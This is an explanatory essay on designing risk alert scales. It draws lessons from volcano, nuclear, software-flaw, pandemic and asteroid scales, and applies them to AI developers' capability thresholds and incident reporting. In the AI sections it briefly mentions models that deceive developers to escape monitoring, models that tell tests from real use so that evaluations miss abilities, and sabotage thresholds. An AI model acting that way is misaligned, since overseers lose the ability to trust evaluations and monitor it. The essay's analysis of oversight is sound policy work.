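# Designing AI Risk Alert Levels That People Will Not Ignore or Misread

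## What an alert level is and how it fails

An alert scale is a short, ordered set of named levels, each with a stated meaning, that ranks a danger so that people can act on it without reading the evidence. The yellow, amber and red warnings in British weather forecasts are an example. A threshold is the stated condition at which one level gives way to the next. A school that sends children home at 38 °C has set a threshold. Volcano observatories have used alert scales since the 1980s, governments use them for terrorism, and the companies and governments that deal with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are now writing their own. Alert scales fail mainly when people ignore or misread them.

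On 15 December 1989 Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, erupted, and a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines. The aircraft fell 4 kilometres before its engines restarted, about 1 kilometre above the nearby peaks. The scientist in charge of the Alaska Volcano Observatory wanted a "simple device" for warning airlines about ash and proposed four colours. At the next staff meeting, attended by perhaps thirty specialists, including geologists, seismologists and experts on mudflows, the scheme grew almost at once into a six-by-six matrix "so as to satisfy everyone" (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018, *Volcano alert level systems*). After the meeting the observatory went back to four colours, which the International Civil Aviation Organization later adopted worldwide.

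The most obvious reason to compress evidence like this is speed. An airline dispatcher with aircraft in the air can act on a colour, but would need a volcanologist to interpret a matrix of thirty-six cells. A shared vocabulary matters too, since a pilot who crosses several countries' airspace needs orange to mean the same thing in each. A level can also be tied to actions agreed on beforehand, so that people argue about evacuation before a crisis rather than during it. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, the level of each zone determines who may enter it, and Japan's volcano levels specify the danger areas and the extent of evacuation. Volcano levels in the United States carry no such instructions, but a change of level still sets off a fixed sequence of telephone calls to the agencies concerned. One manager in the US volcano programme described the level as "the excuse to get into communications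 and dialogue" with very busy people.

Reducing an assessment to a single colour loses information. A scientist at the Alaska observatory told Fearnley and Beaven that "you can't just project a ten-dimensional problem down to one dimension" and expect to keep its complexity. The US levels cover eruptive activity but leave out gas, mudflows and hot-spring explosions, so several observatories run separate scales for those. Someone who sees orange also cannot tell whether earthquakes or gas readings produced it, or how good the readings were. Forecasters use the word "confidence" for the strength of the evidence behind an estimate, as distinct from how likely the event is.

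In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale objects that alert levels imply an ability to predict that volcanologists' knowledge of the volcano does not support. He would have scientists publish probabilities and leave the decisions to officials. His objection has some support. Fearnley and Beaven cite a count by Winson and colleagues, who found that only 30 per cent of the warnings issued before sizeable eruptions between 1990 and 2013 accurately reflected the hazard. But a mayor told that the probability is 20 per cent still has to decide what to do, and Fearnley and Beaven would rather keep the levels and support them with meetings, calls and plans.

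A single level can also hide the difference between a likely harm and a severe one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Suppose one danger has an even chance of killing two people and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand. Both have an expected toll of one death, so a scale that multiplies probability by deaths puts them at the same level. An emergency planner would want an ambulance on standby for the first and, for the second, an evacuation plan they expect never to use.

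### Hits, false alarms and misses

An alert is a hit if the danger occurs, as when a smoke alarm sounds during a kitchen fire. It is a false alarm if the danger does not occur, as when the smoke alarm sounds over burnt toast. A miss is a danger that arrives without an alert, as when a smoke alarm with a flat battery stays silent through a fire. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*, a short guide to flood warnings, calls the fourth case, no alarm and no flood, a "correct negative".

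How these four cases divide up depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all the occasions examined on which the event occurs. If ten of last year's 365 nights brought frost, the base rate of frost was just under 3 per cent. The base rate is the sum of hits and misses, divided by the total (US University Corporation for Atmospheric Research [UCAR], 2018).

Take an invented river gauge that catches nine floods out of ten and sounds wrongly on one dry day in ten. Over 1,000 days with ten floods, it gives this record:

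| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 9 hits | 99 false alarms |
| Alarm silent | 1 miss | 891 correct negatives |

The gauge caught 90 per cent of the floods, but only 9 of its 108 alarms, or one in twelve, came before a flood. On a river that floods on 100 days in 1,000, the same gauge, with the same accuracy, would give 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half its alarms would be right. Designers of warnings for rare disasters should expect most alerts to be false unless the instrument almost never sounds by mistake.

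Warnings can be honest even when most alarms are false. Calibration is the match between stated likelihoods and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. If the river authority announces each alarm on the first river as "a one in twelve chance of a flood", its warnings are perfectly calibrated, but people downstream will carry their furniture upstairs for nothing eleven times out of twelve, and they may stop doing it. Alert fatigue is the decline in response that follows many alerts, most of which need no action. A familiar example is a car alarm that goes off so often that nobody on the street looks out of the window.

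### Ignored, or misread

The best evidence on how people come to ignore alerts comes from hospitals, where computer systems interrupt doctors all day with warnings about allergies, doses and clashing drugs. Doctors override some kinds of drug alert more than 90 per cent of the time, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and the habit carries over to the alerts that are right. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the people who govern these systems said they most feared an alert that failed to fire, and judged too few alerts a worse risk than too many. Each miss they avoid this way brings some number of false alarms, which take up doctors' attention.

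Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about alert fatigue. One described alerts as "part of the furniture" and admitted missing warnings that a prescription was about to run out. Another compared the work to "whack-a-mole". The frequency of alerts was only part of the problem. Doctors also dismissed alerts that arrived at the wrong moment, such as a reminder about a resuscitation plan when they had opened the chart for something else. Some did not know how they were supposed to respond, and one picked whatever seemed to make sense because "no one told me how". Others said some alerts took too much effort to interpret.

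So an alert becomes less effective when it is frequent, when it is vague, or when it gives the reader nothing they can do. In the interviews, several doctors felt that they could recognise an alert at a glance and close it without fatigue, and some alerts that they closed quickly had still prompted a useful thought. An override rate of 90 per cent therefore overstates the loss, though interviews with twenty volunteers cannot show by how much.

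People can stop heeding an alert level that stays the same for too long. Kilauea in Hawaii erupts so constantly that its level stayed at orange, and users told Fearnley and Beaven that orange had become the status quo and nothing to worry about. An emergency manager compared this to the US colour code for terrorism, which often stayed at one level for years. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration pointed out that this is dangerous for pilots, since a volcano at orange can also erupt suddenly.

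The same orange alert has misled a pilot in the opposite direction. A commercial pilot who flew regularly in Alaska, where orange means unrest with a growing chance of an ashy eruption, saw that Kilauea was at orange and expected a diversion, or at least an ash advisory. Neither came, and the aircraft landed normally. Kilauea was erupting, but its ash plume was so small that it closed only the low airspace right beside the volcano. The pilot paid attention to the alert but misread it because orange covers both an eruption that may be imminent and one already under way that poses little threat.

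This kind of misreading has deeper causes than one badly drafted level. Fearnley and Beaven draw on 93 interviews with scientists and users at the five US volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009. The scientists saw the level as a concise description of what the volcano was doing, while town officials and emergency managers saw it as a measure of how urgently the volcano needed their attention. Both readings are sensible, but they conflict whenever a volcano is very active and harms nobody. Misreading can therefore happen without carelessness on either side if the sender and reader never compare what they mean by a level.

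Fixing one failure can make the other worse. A careful reader of the six-by-six matrix would have had little doubt about Redoubt's condition, but few dispatchers would have read it. More levels and longer definitions reduce misreading, but people pay less attention to them. People notice a single loud signal more readily, but they have to guess what it means.

### Why AI needs two kinds of alert

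An AI developer is any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models. The developers that matter most for alert scales, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic risk from AI, sets its threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Developers learn what a model can do through capability evaluations, which are systematic tests run before or after release. One kind, the uplift study, gives the same task to people who have the model and to people who have, for example, only the internet. The difference in performance between the two groups measures how much the model helps.

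The word "incident" is less settled. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

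A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) runs ten AI incidents through a set of escalation criteria. One was a near miss in which a platform for AI agents left a database exposed. The damage rated 2 to 3 on a five-point severity scale, but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the exposure.

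An incident scale is an alert scale for harm and near misses that have already happened. Near misses belong on it because they provide most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Because harmless incidents can make up so much of the reporting, the lowest threshold needs care. A system that invites every small report can receive more than it can handle.

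But an incident scale cannot register a danger until something has gone wrong, and with AI that may be too late. During 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The developers added these safeguards without waiting for an attack. A capability scale is an alert scale that rates what an AI system has become able to do, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

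Gomez and colleagues explain that waiting for harm works badly for AI because the harm happens outside the developer's systems. A developer may see its model help with a weapon and never learn what the user did next. They propose escalating before harm is confirmed when the time to intervene is short, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Public health already works this way. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

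California's law contains the beginnings of both scales. Large developers must publish a framework with thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident rules focus mostly on confirmed harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, but a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury.

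Using one scale for both incidents and capabilities would repeat the fault in Hawaii's orange, because the same level could mean "people have been hurt" on one day and "nobody has been hurt, but this model could help someone cause harm" on another. Different people also need the two messages. After an incident, the urgent work is to contain the damage and repair the system. A new capability calls for preparation. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a US government coordinator that would pass reports of such capabilities to the agencies able to build defences. A false alarm also means something different on each scale. If developers add safeguards after a capability alert and no attack follows, the alert may have been wrong, or the safeguards may have worked. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often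 distinguish a test from real use, so an evaluation can also miss a dangerous ability.

The designer of either scale first has to decide what its levels measure, and can compare that choice with the scales that AI developers and regulators already use. The designer then decides who acts at each level and what they do. Thresholds and the rules for moving up and down depend on those decisions, because a threshold is not worth measuring if crossing it changes nobody's conduct. The wording of likelihood comes after the thresholds and needs to be tested on readers, who may not interpret words, numbers and colours as the sender intended. Once the scale is in use, the designer has to keep people from learning to ignore the alerts and check the levels against what happened.

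## Deciding what the level measures

An alert level can measure one of four things. For a river, it could measure the likelihood of a flood tonight, the severity of a flood (how much damage it has done or would do), the present state of the river (how high the water is now), or a combination of likelihood and severity. These tend to rise together, so a designer can write a whole scale without noticing the need to choose between them. But the damage estimate can keep rising while the water falls, and a flood that is certain to happen may cover only one field. If the scale's name and wording don't specify what the level measures, readers assume it measures whatever their own decision depends on.

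Five well-known scales have all had this trouble:

| Scale | Levels | What the level measures |
|---|---|---|
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) | 0 to 7 | Severity of an event that has happened |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for software flaws | 0.0 to 10.0 | Severity of a flaw if someone exploits it |
| New Zealand's Volcanic Alert Level | 0 to 5 | Present state of the volcano |
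| World Health Organization (WHO) influenza pandemic phases, 2009 | 1 to 6 | Present state of the outbreak, mainly how far it has spread |
| Torino scale, for asteroids | 0 to 10 | Likelihood and severity combined |

None of the five rates likelihood alone, as Britain's terrorism threat levels do.

### Severity read as danger

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency wrote the nuclear scale in 1990. The IAEA calls levels 1 to 3 "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 "accidents". Events at each level are about ten times as severe as those at the level below, according to the IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

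On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. A week later the Japanese regulator gave the accident a provisional level 5, "accident with wider consequences" (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*). On 12 April it raised the rating to 7, the top of the scale, because it now counted three reactors as one event instead of rating them separately, and because it had better figures for the radioactive material that had escaped. The plant had not got worse. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan pointed out in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) that radiation around the site was gradually falling, and on the day of the re-rating the IAEA (2011) reported early signs of recovery in the plant's electrical power and instruments.

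People following the news saw the rating rise from 5 to 7 in the middle of a crisis. If the scale measured present danger, that rise would be a reason to leave home. The society published its comments because "many people may misunderstand the news".

Level 7 also invited a comparison with Chernobyl, the only other accident to have reached it. Despite its headline, UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011) quoted an IAEA official who put the release at about 10 per cent of Chernobyl's. Lower on the scale, a tenfold difference is worth a whole level, but the rating could not reflect it here because 7 is the highest level. A headline and an expert society's worry cannot show how many people misread the rating, but they do show that the error was to overestimate the accident's severity.

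The IAEA's web page *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* explains that the scale is not a notification or reporting system for emergency response. But regulators publish ratings during emergencies, and people nearby have little reason to think that these official ratings describe only the accident so far.

Software security has a similar problem. CVSS gives each flaw a score out of 10, and companies use the scores to decide what to repair first. Under the current version of CVSS, the NVD, the US government's database of known flaws, labels a flaw "medium" from 4.0, "high" from 7.0 and "critical" from 9.0. The base score, the one most readers see, rates how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. It leaves out whether any attacker is using the flaw and whether the company runs the affected software where an attacker could reach it.

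Suppose a company finds a flaw with a CVSS base score of 9.8 on a test machine with no network connection, and another with a score of 6.5 on a public web server that criminals are attacking this week. A manager who repairs flaws in order of score will start with the test machine. FIRST, the association of security teams that owns CVSS, has argued against this use of the score for years. Its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", and the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats the point. The security company Sophos, in an analysis of how organisations decide what to repair, also attributes some of the criticism of CVSS to how they use it.

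In version 4.0, FIRST also renamed the score to show which measures it includes. A score from the base measures alone is now "CVSS-B", adding information about current attacks makes it "CVSS-BT", and adding details of the company's own systems as well makes it "CVSS-BTE". This is the most direct attempt among the five scales to put the quantity into the title, but it helps only readers who know what the letters stand for. If nobody supplies the extra information, the formula still produces a complete score out of 10, using default values that assume attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

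### Present state read as a forecast

GeoNet, New Zealand's hazard monitoring service, has used its Volcanic Alert Level since 1994. Levels 0 to 2 describe increasing unrest and levels 3 to 5 describe eruptions of increasing size. On 18 November 2019 GeoNet raised Whakaari, also called White Island, from level 1 to level 2. In the notice, which Rotorua Now published, GeoNet said that the level "is not a forecast of future activity" and that eruptions could still occur with little or no warning. Tourists continued to visit. At 2:11 pm on 9 December the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died.

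GeoNet's *Whakaari Volcano* records that the level stood at 4 during the eruption and then at 3. On 12 December, after three days without another eruption, GeoNet lowered it to 2. GNS Science's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019) reports that volcanic tremor was very high that day and that scientists put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50 to 60 per cent. GNS Science, the research institute that runs GeoNet, had to explain that the lower level did not mean a lower risk. Level 2 was correct by the scale's definition, because the volcano was restless and was not erupting, but anyone deciding whether to land on the island needed to know how likely another eruption was.

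The level did not measure harm either. GeoNet noted in its summary that the level "relates only to volcanic activity, and not impact", and that even small eruptions can be devastating. An eruption that GeoNet rated as moderate killed nearly half the people present.

Clear disclaimers did not prevent misreading, because readers tend to take a level as a measure of urgency, as the American officials did in Fearnley and Beaven's interviews. New Zealand's notices were accurate, but a disclaimer in the third paragraph is lost when people repeat only the number. The word "alert" in the scale's name also suggests a warning about the future.

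Volcanologists have a good reason to prefer levels that describe the present state, because they can observe whether a volcano is erupting, while a forecast may well be wrong. GNS Science keeps the two separate by publishing the state as a level and the likelihood as a percentage. A recovery team needed that percentage on 12 December, and it was available. It should have had its own name and at least as much prominence as the level.

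WHO chose to measure the present state for much the same reason. When it revised its six pandemic phases in 2009, it wanted to base them on "observable phenomena", according to its guidance. Phases 1 to 3 were for preparation and phases 4 to 6 for response. To declare a pandemic, WHO needed to see outbreaks in the general population of at least two countries in one of its regions, and in at least one other region. WHO declared phase 6 in June 2009, after H1N1 swine flu met that test.

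Phase 6 was the top of the scale, so people took it to mean the worst kind of disease. H1N1 turned out to be mild for most people who caught it. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's senior influenza expert, later conceded that "confusion about phases and level of severity remains a very vexing issue", as CTV News reported. He added that WHO had not conveyed its uncertainty, and that many people took this as secrecy.

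A health agency can count countries with outbreaks within weeks. Severity takes longer to establish, because early case counts miss people with mild illness and make the disease look deadlier than it is. WHO therefore based its scale on geographic spread, which it could measure early, while the public wanted to know how frightened to be. Measuring spread was defensible, but the scale was poorly labeled.

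*WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (Cheng, 2011) reports that an expert panel reviewing the response found the definition of a pandemic and its phases "needlessly complex" and also wanted WHO to assess severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) and defined a pandemic as a "period of global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype" (Medical Xpress, 2013). The new wording is easier to follow but still measures spread, so a mild new flu that reached every continent would be a pandemic under either system.

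The World Health Assembly went further in June 2024, when it amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on diseases that cross borders. The amendments, which took effect in most countries in September 2025, created a "pandemic emergency", a step above the existing "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, a communicable disease must meet four conditions. It must have spread widely in several countries, exceed what their health systems can handle, cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid, coordinated international action. A high risk of meeting any of the first three conditions counts as meeting it.

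The 2009 virus would probably not have met the second condition, so the new term gives the public information about harm that phase 6 did not. But the term covers both current and expected conditions, so WHO will have to explain each time whether hospitals are already overwhelmed or experts expect them to be.

### One number for a busy reader

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the best-known combined scale. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 at a meeting in Torino. The level depends on the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth and on the energy of the impact. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel acknowledged that such a problem cannot be perfectly translated into one dimension, and recommended always reporting the level with the date of the close encounter.

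In an interview for Rayl's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (2005), Binzel defended the single number, calling the Torino scale a "decoder ring". A reporter who hears that an asteroid rates 1 can look up the level and see at once that there is no story. Binzel contrasted the Torino scale with the Palermo scale, which specialists use. A Palermo rating is log₁₀(*p* / (*f* × *T*)), where *p* is the probability of an impact, *f* is the yearly frequency of impacts at least as energetic, and *T* is the number of years until the encounter. A rating of 0 means that the asteroid is as likely to strike as some unknown object of that size or larger in the meantime, and −2 means that it is a hundred times less likely. The Palermo scale accounts for time, which the Torino scale ignores, but few reporters could use it unaided. Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society told Gizmodo,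 for *An Asteroid Has a 1-in-63 Chance of Hitting Earth in 2032*, that the Torino scale is "too simplified to satisfy people" and the Palermo scale too complicated for much of the public.

The original wording of the Torino scale frightened people. Astronomers had described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring", meaning that someone should keep tracking the object. Binzel told Rayl that the public took it to mean scientists were worried. The revised wording, which became widely known in 2005, describes level 1 as "a routine discovery" and changes levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". Binzel's team had concluded that the problem was the description beside each number, and left the calculations unchanged.

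Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the hardest test of the new wording. Astronomers discovered it on 27 December 2024 and soon found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the chance passed 1 per cent and the rating rose to level 3, making it the first asteroid above level 2 since Apophis in 2004, according to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale alert*. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) puts the chance at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and 1.5 per cent the next day, then 0.28 per cent and finally 0.004 per cent. The rating fell to 0. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century, according to Farnocchia (2026) in *Thermophysical characterization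 of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

This rise and fall was normal. Each new observation narrows the region of space through which the asteroid might pass. While that region includes the Earth, the Earth takes up a growing share of it and the probability of impact rises. Once the Earth falls outside, the probability drops to almost nothing. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) reports that by mid-January Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits for NASA, had already worked out a 70 per cent chance that the probability would pass 1 per cent. Journalists still kept asking why the odds were changing.

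The combined scale did some things well. The description of level 3 on NASA's CNEOS page about the scale says that new observations will most likely lower the rating to 0, and they did. Borzych's review for NASA examined 70 major articles and found most of the coverage factual, though this finding deserves somewhat less weight because NASA was reviewing its own performance. Griffin recalls more alarm in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids*, writing that by February the press regularly called the object a "city killer". Still, it isn't clear that a probability alone would have worked better. *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?*, an article in Popular Science, judged that the percentage without context had given the public little guidance.

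But the single number did not show people whether the warning was meant for them, which was what they most needed to know. Under the CNEOS definition, level 3 merits attention from astronomers, and from the public and officials only "if the encounter is less than a decade away". The date is not part of the rating. Gizmodo told readers that level 3 meant an encounter "meriting attention by astronomers", while NPR (2025) quoted the clause about the public. Both quoted the definition correctly, and the public clause applied because the encounter was less than eight years away.

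The combination also makes a step on the scale hard to interpret. Levels 3 and 4 share the same 1 per cent threshold and differ only in how much an impact would destroy. Apophis rated a 4 and 2024 YR4 a 3 at similar peak probabilities, because Apophis is more than five times as wide. Further up, the order can conflict with the size of the danger. An asteroid with a 20 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe can rate no higher than 7, while one that is certain to flatten a single town rates 8, although the first has by far the larger expected toll. Binzel could rightly reply that certainty calls for evacuation now, but then the scale is ranking urgency at that point and expected harm elsewhere.

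Almost all the news about 2024 YR4 was about the likelihood of impact. Estimates of its width stayed at 40 to 90 metres while the rating went up and down, and astronomers narrowed them to about 60 metres only after the rating had reached 0. A statement such as "3 per cent chance of impact in 2032; damage to one city if it hits; further observations will probably rule it out" is about as quick to read as "Torino 3" with its definition, and readers can also see which part has changed. Binzel was right that busy readers need someone else to interpret the risk for them. Here the sentence provides that interpretation, and a designer can attach one like it to a scale that measures one thing.

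### Choosing the quantity

An alert scale should measure one quantity, and its title should name that quantity. To choose it, the designer asks what the intended reader has to decide and whether the sender can measure what that decision depends on. A ferry operator deciding whether to land passengers on a volcano needs the likelihood of an eruption over the next day, while a regulator comparing accidents across decades needs their severity.

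When the reader needs something that the sender cannot yet measure, as with the severity of H1N1, the sender should rate what it can measure and list the missing quantity beside the level as "not yet known". When the reader needs two quantities, two short scales, or a level and a percentage, are safer than one scale that combines them. "Volcanic Activity Level" would be a plainer name than "Volcanic Alert Level". "Nuclear Accident Severity, estimated to 12 April" would have made Fukushima's level 7 rating harder to misread.

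There is less evidence that the naming half of the rule works than that the problem exists. FIRST's relabelling of CVSS scores is the closest thing to a trial, and a new title will not stop every reader from panicking at a high number. But a title is easy to change before a scale is in use, and much harder to change once pilots, tour operators or ministries have built their procedures around it. For AI, an incident scale would have "severity" in its title and a capability scale would have "capability", with any estimate of how likely an attack is published separately.

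## The scales AI already has

The big AI developers have been publishing capability scales since 2023, while researchers and governments have produced the incident scales. Few of these scales look like a volcano's colour code, and several have no named levels, only a threshold that a model or an event can cross.

### Anthropic's safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

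Anthropic then moved away from these levels in stages. "ASL-3" at first meant both a kind of model and the protections around it. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the term for the protections and gave capabilities their own thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still the latest version on 2 December, ASLs describe only the protections that existing models have. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models, so the policy instead describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

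Four thresholds remain. A model crosses the lowest if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The next covers models that could help a well-funded team make new weapons by replacing one of the few world-class specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a global catastrophe. The last covers automated research, especially on AI itself.

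The policy lists the measures for its thresholds in two columns. The first contains Anthropic's own plans. For known weapons, the company will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers (automatic filters) that block dangerous requests. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which are often stricter and which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. For models past the research threshold, Anthropic does promise to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

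The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They approve a Risk Report every three to six months, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve.

The research threshold shows how hard such a line is to apply. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, that is a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would have to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).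 In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic's August Risk Report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to the unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private data, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed the line (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,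 2026).

On 9 November, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Most readers would take the threshold as a description of the present, but a forecast can satisfy it. The reverse confusion occurred at Whakaari, where readers mistook a description of the present for a forecast.

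Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several projects, including logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It does not by itself require a pause. But on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allows Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit, so the decision was consistent with it, but nobody could have inferred the pause from the threshold.

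### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. The April 2025 revision kept only the top two, and applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could open new routes to such harm. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help to make a known threat, while "Critical" includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

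OpenAI may not release a model rated High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, because theft or misuse inside the company could do damage before release. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. A board committee oversees both. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards.

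Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised in September 2025. Each is a level of capability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and the framework takes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each level. A model crosses it if, based on testing, the model might reach the level before the next round of tests. Crossing the threshold starts a response plan. Before the general release of a model that has reached the level, the company's governance bodies must review a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

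In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks but, in Google's judgement, did not reach the risk level itself. Reporting the alert is more informative than reporting only "not reached", because security teams learn that a later model may reach the level. But outsiders still have to trust Google about how wide the safety margin is.

### Levels nobody can rule out

Tests often fail to show whether a model is dangerous. Even if a model answers every question on a virology exam, nobody may have run the long and expensive study needed to show whether a novice could use those answers in a laboratory. Developers now tend to choose the higher risk level when they are unsure. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It had clearly ruled that out for every earlier model but could not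 do so for this one. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

This is a sensible way to choose safeguards. If the developer is wrong, some biology students will get needless refusals, whereas waiting for proof could allow an attack. But the practice changes what the level measures. "High" used to mean that a model had shown an ability, and now it can also mean that the tests have become too easy to rule that ability out.

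An outsider can't tell from the label which of these cases applies. A health ministry that reads "High" may believe that a chatbot can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, when the developer means only that it hasn't been able to rule this out. If a later model is shown to have this ability, it will get the same label, so the label won't alert the ministry to the change. Adding one word, as in "High, precautionary" or "High, demonstrated", would distinguish the two cases.

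Developers also apply this practice unevenly. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which it would have had to produce in some form if the model had crossed. Similar doubt led to a higher level in biology but only to an extra report in research, so an outsider who takes "not crossed" to mean "clearly below" will be wrong about research.

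Most of the evidence behind a level also stays private. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose this publicly, which helps somewhat, but readers still have little means of checking the two organisations' verdict.

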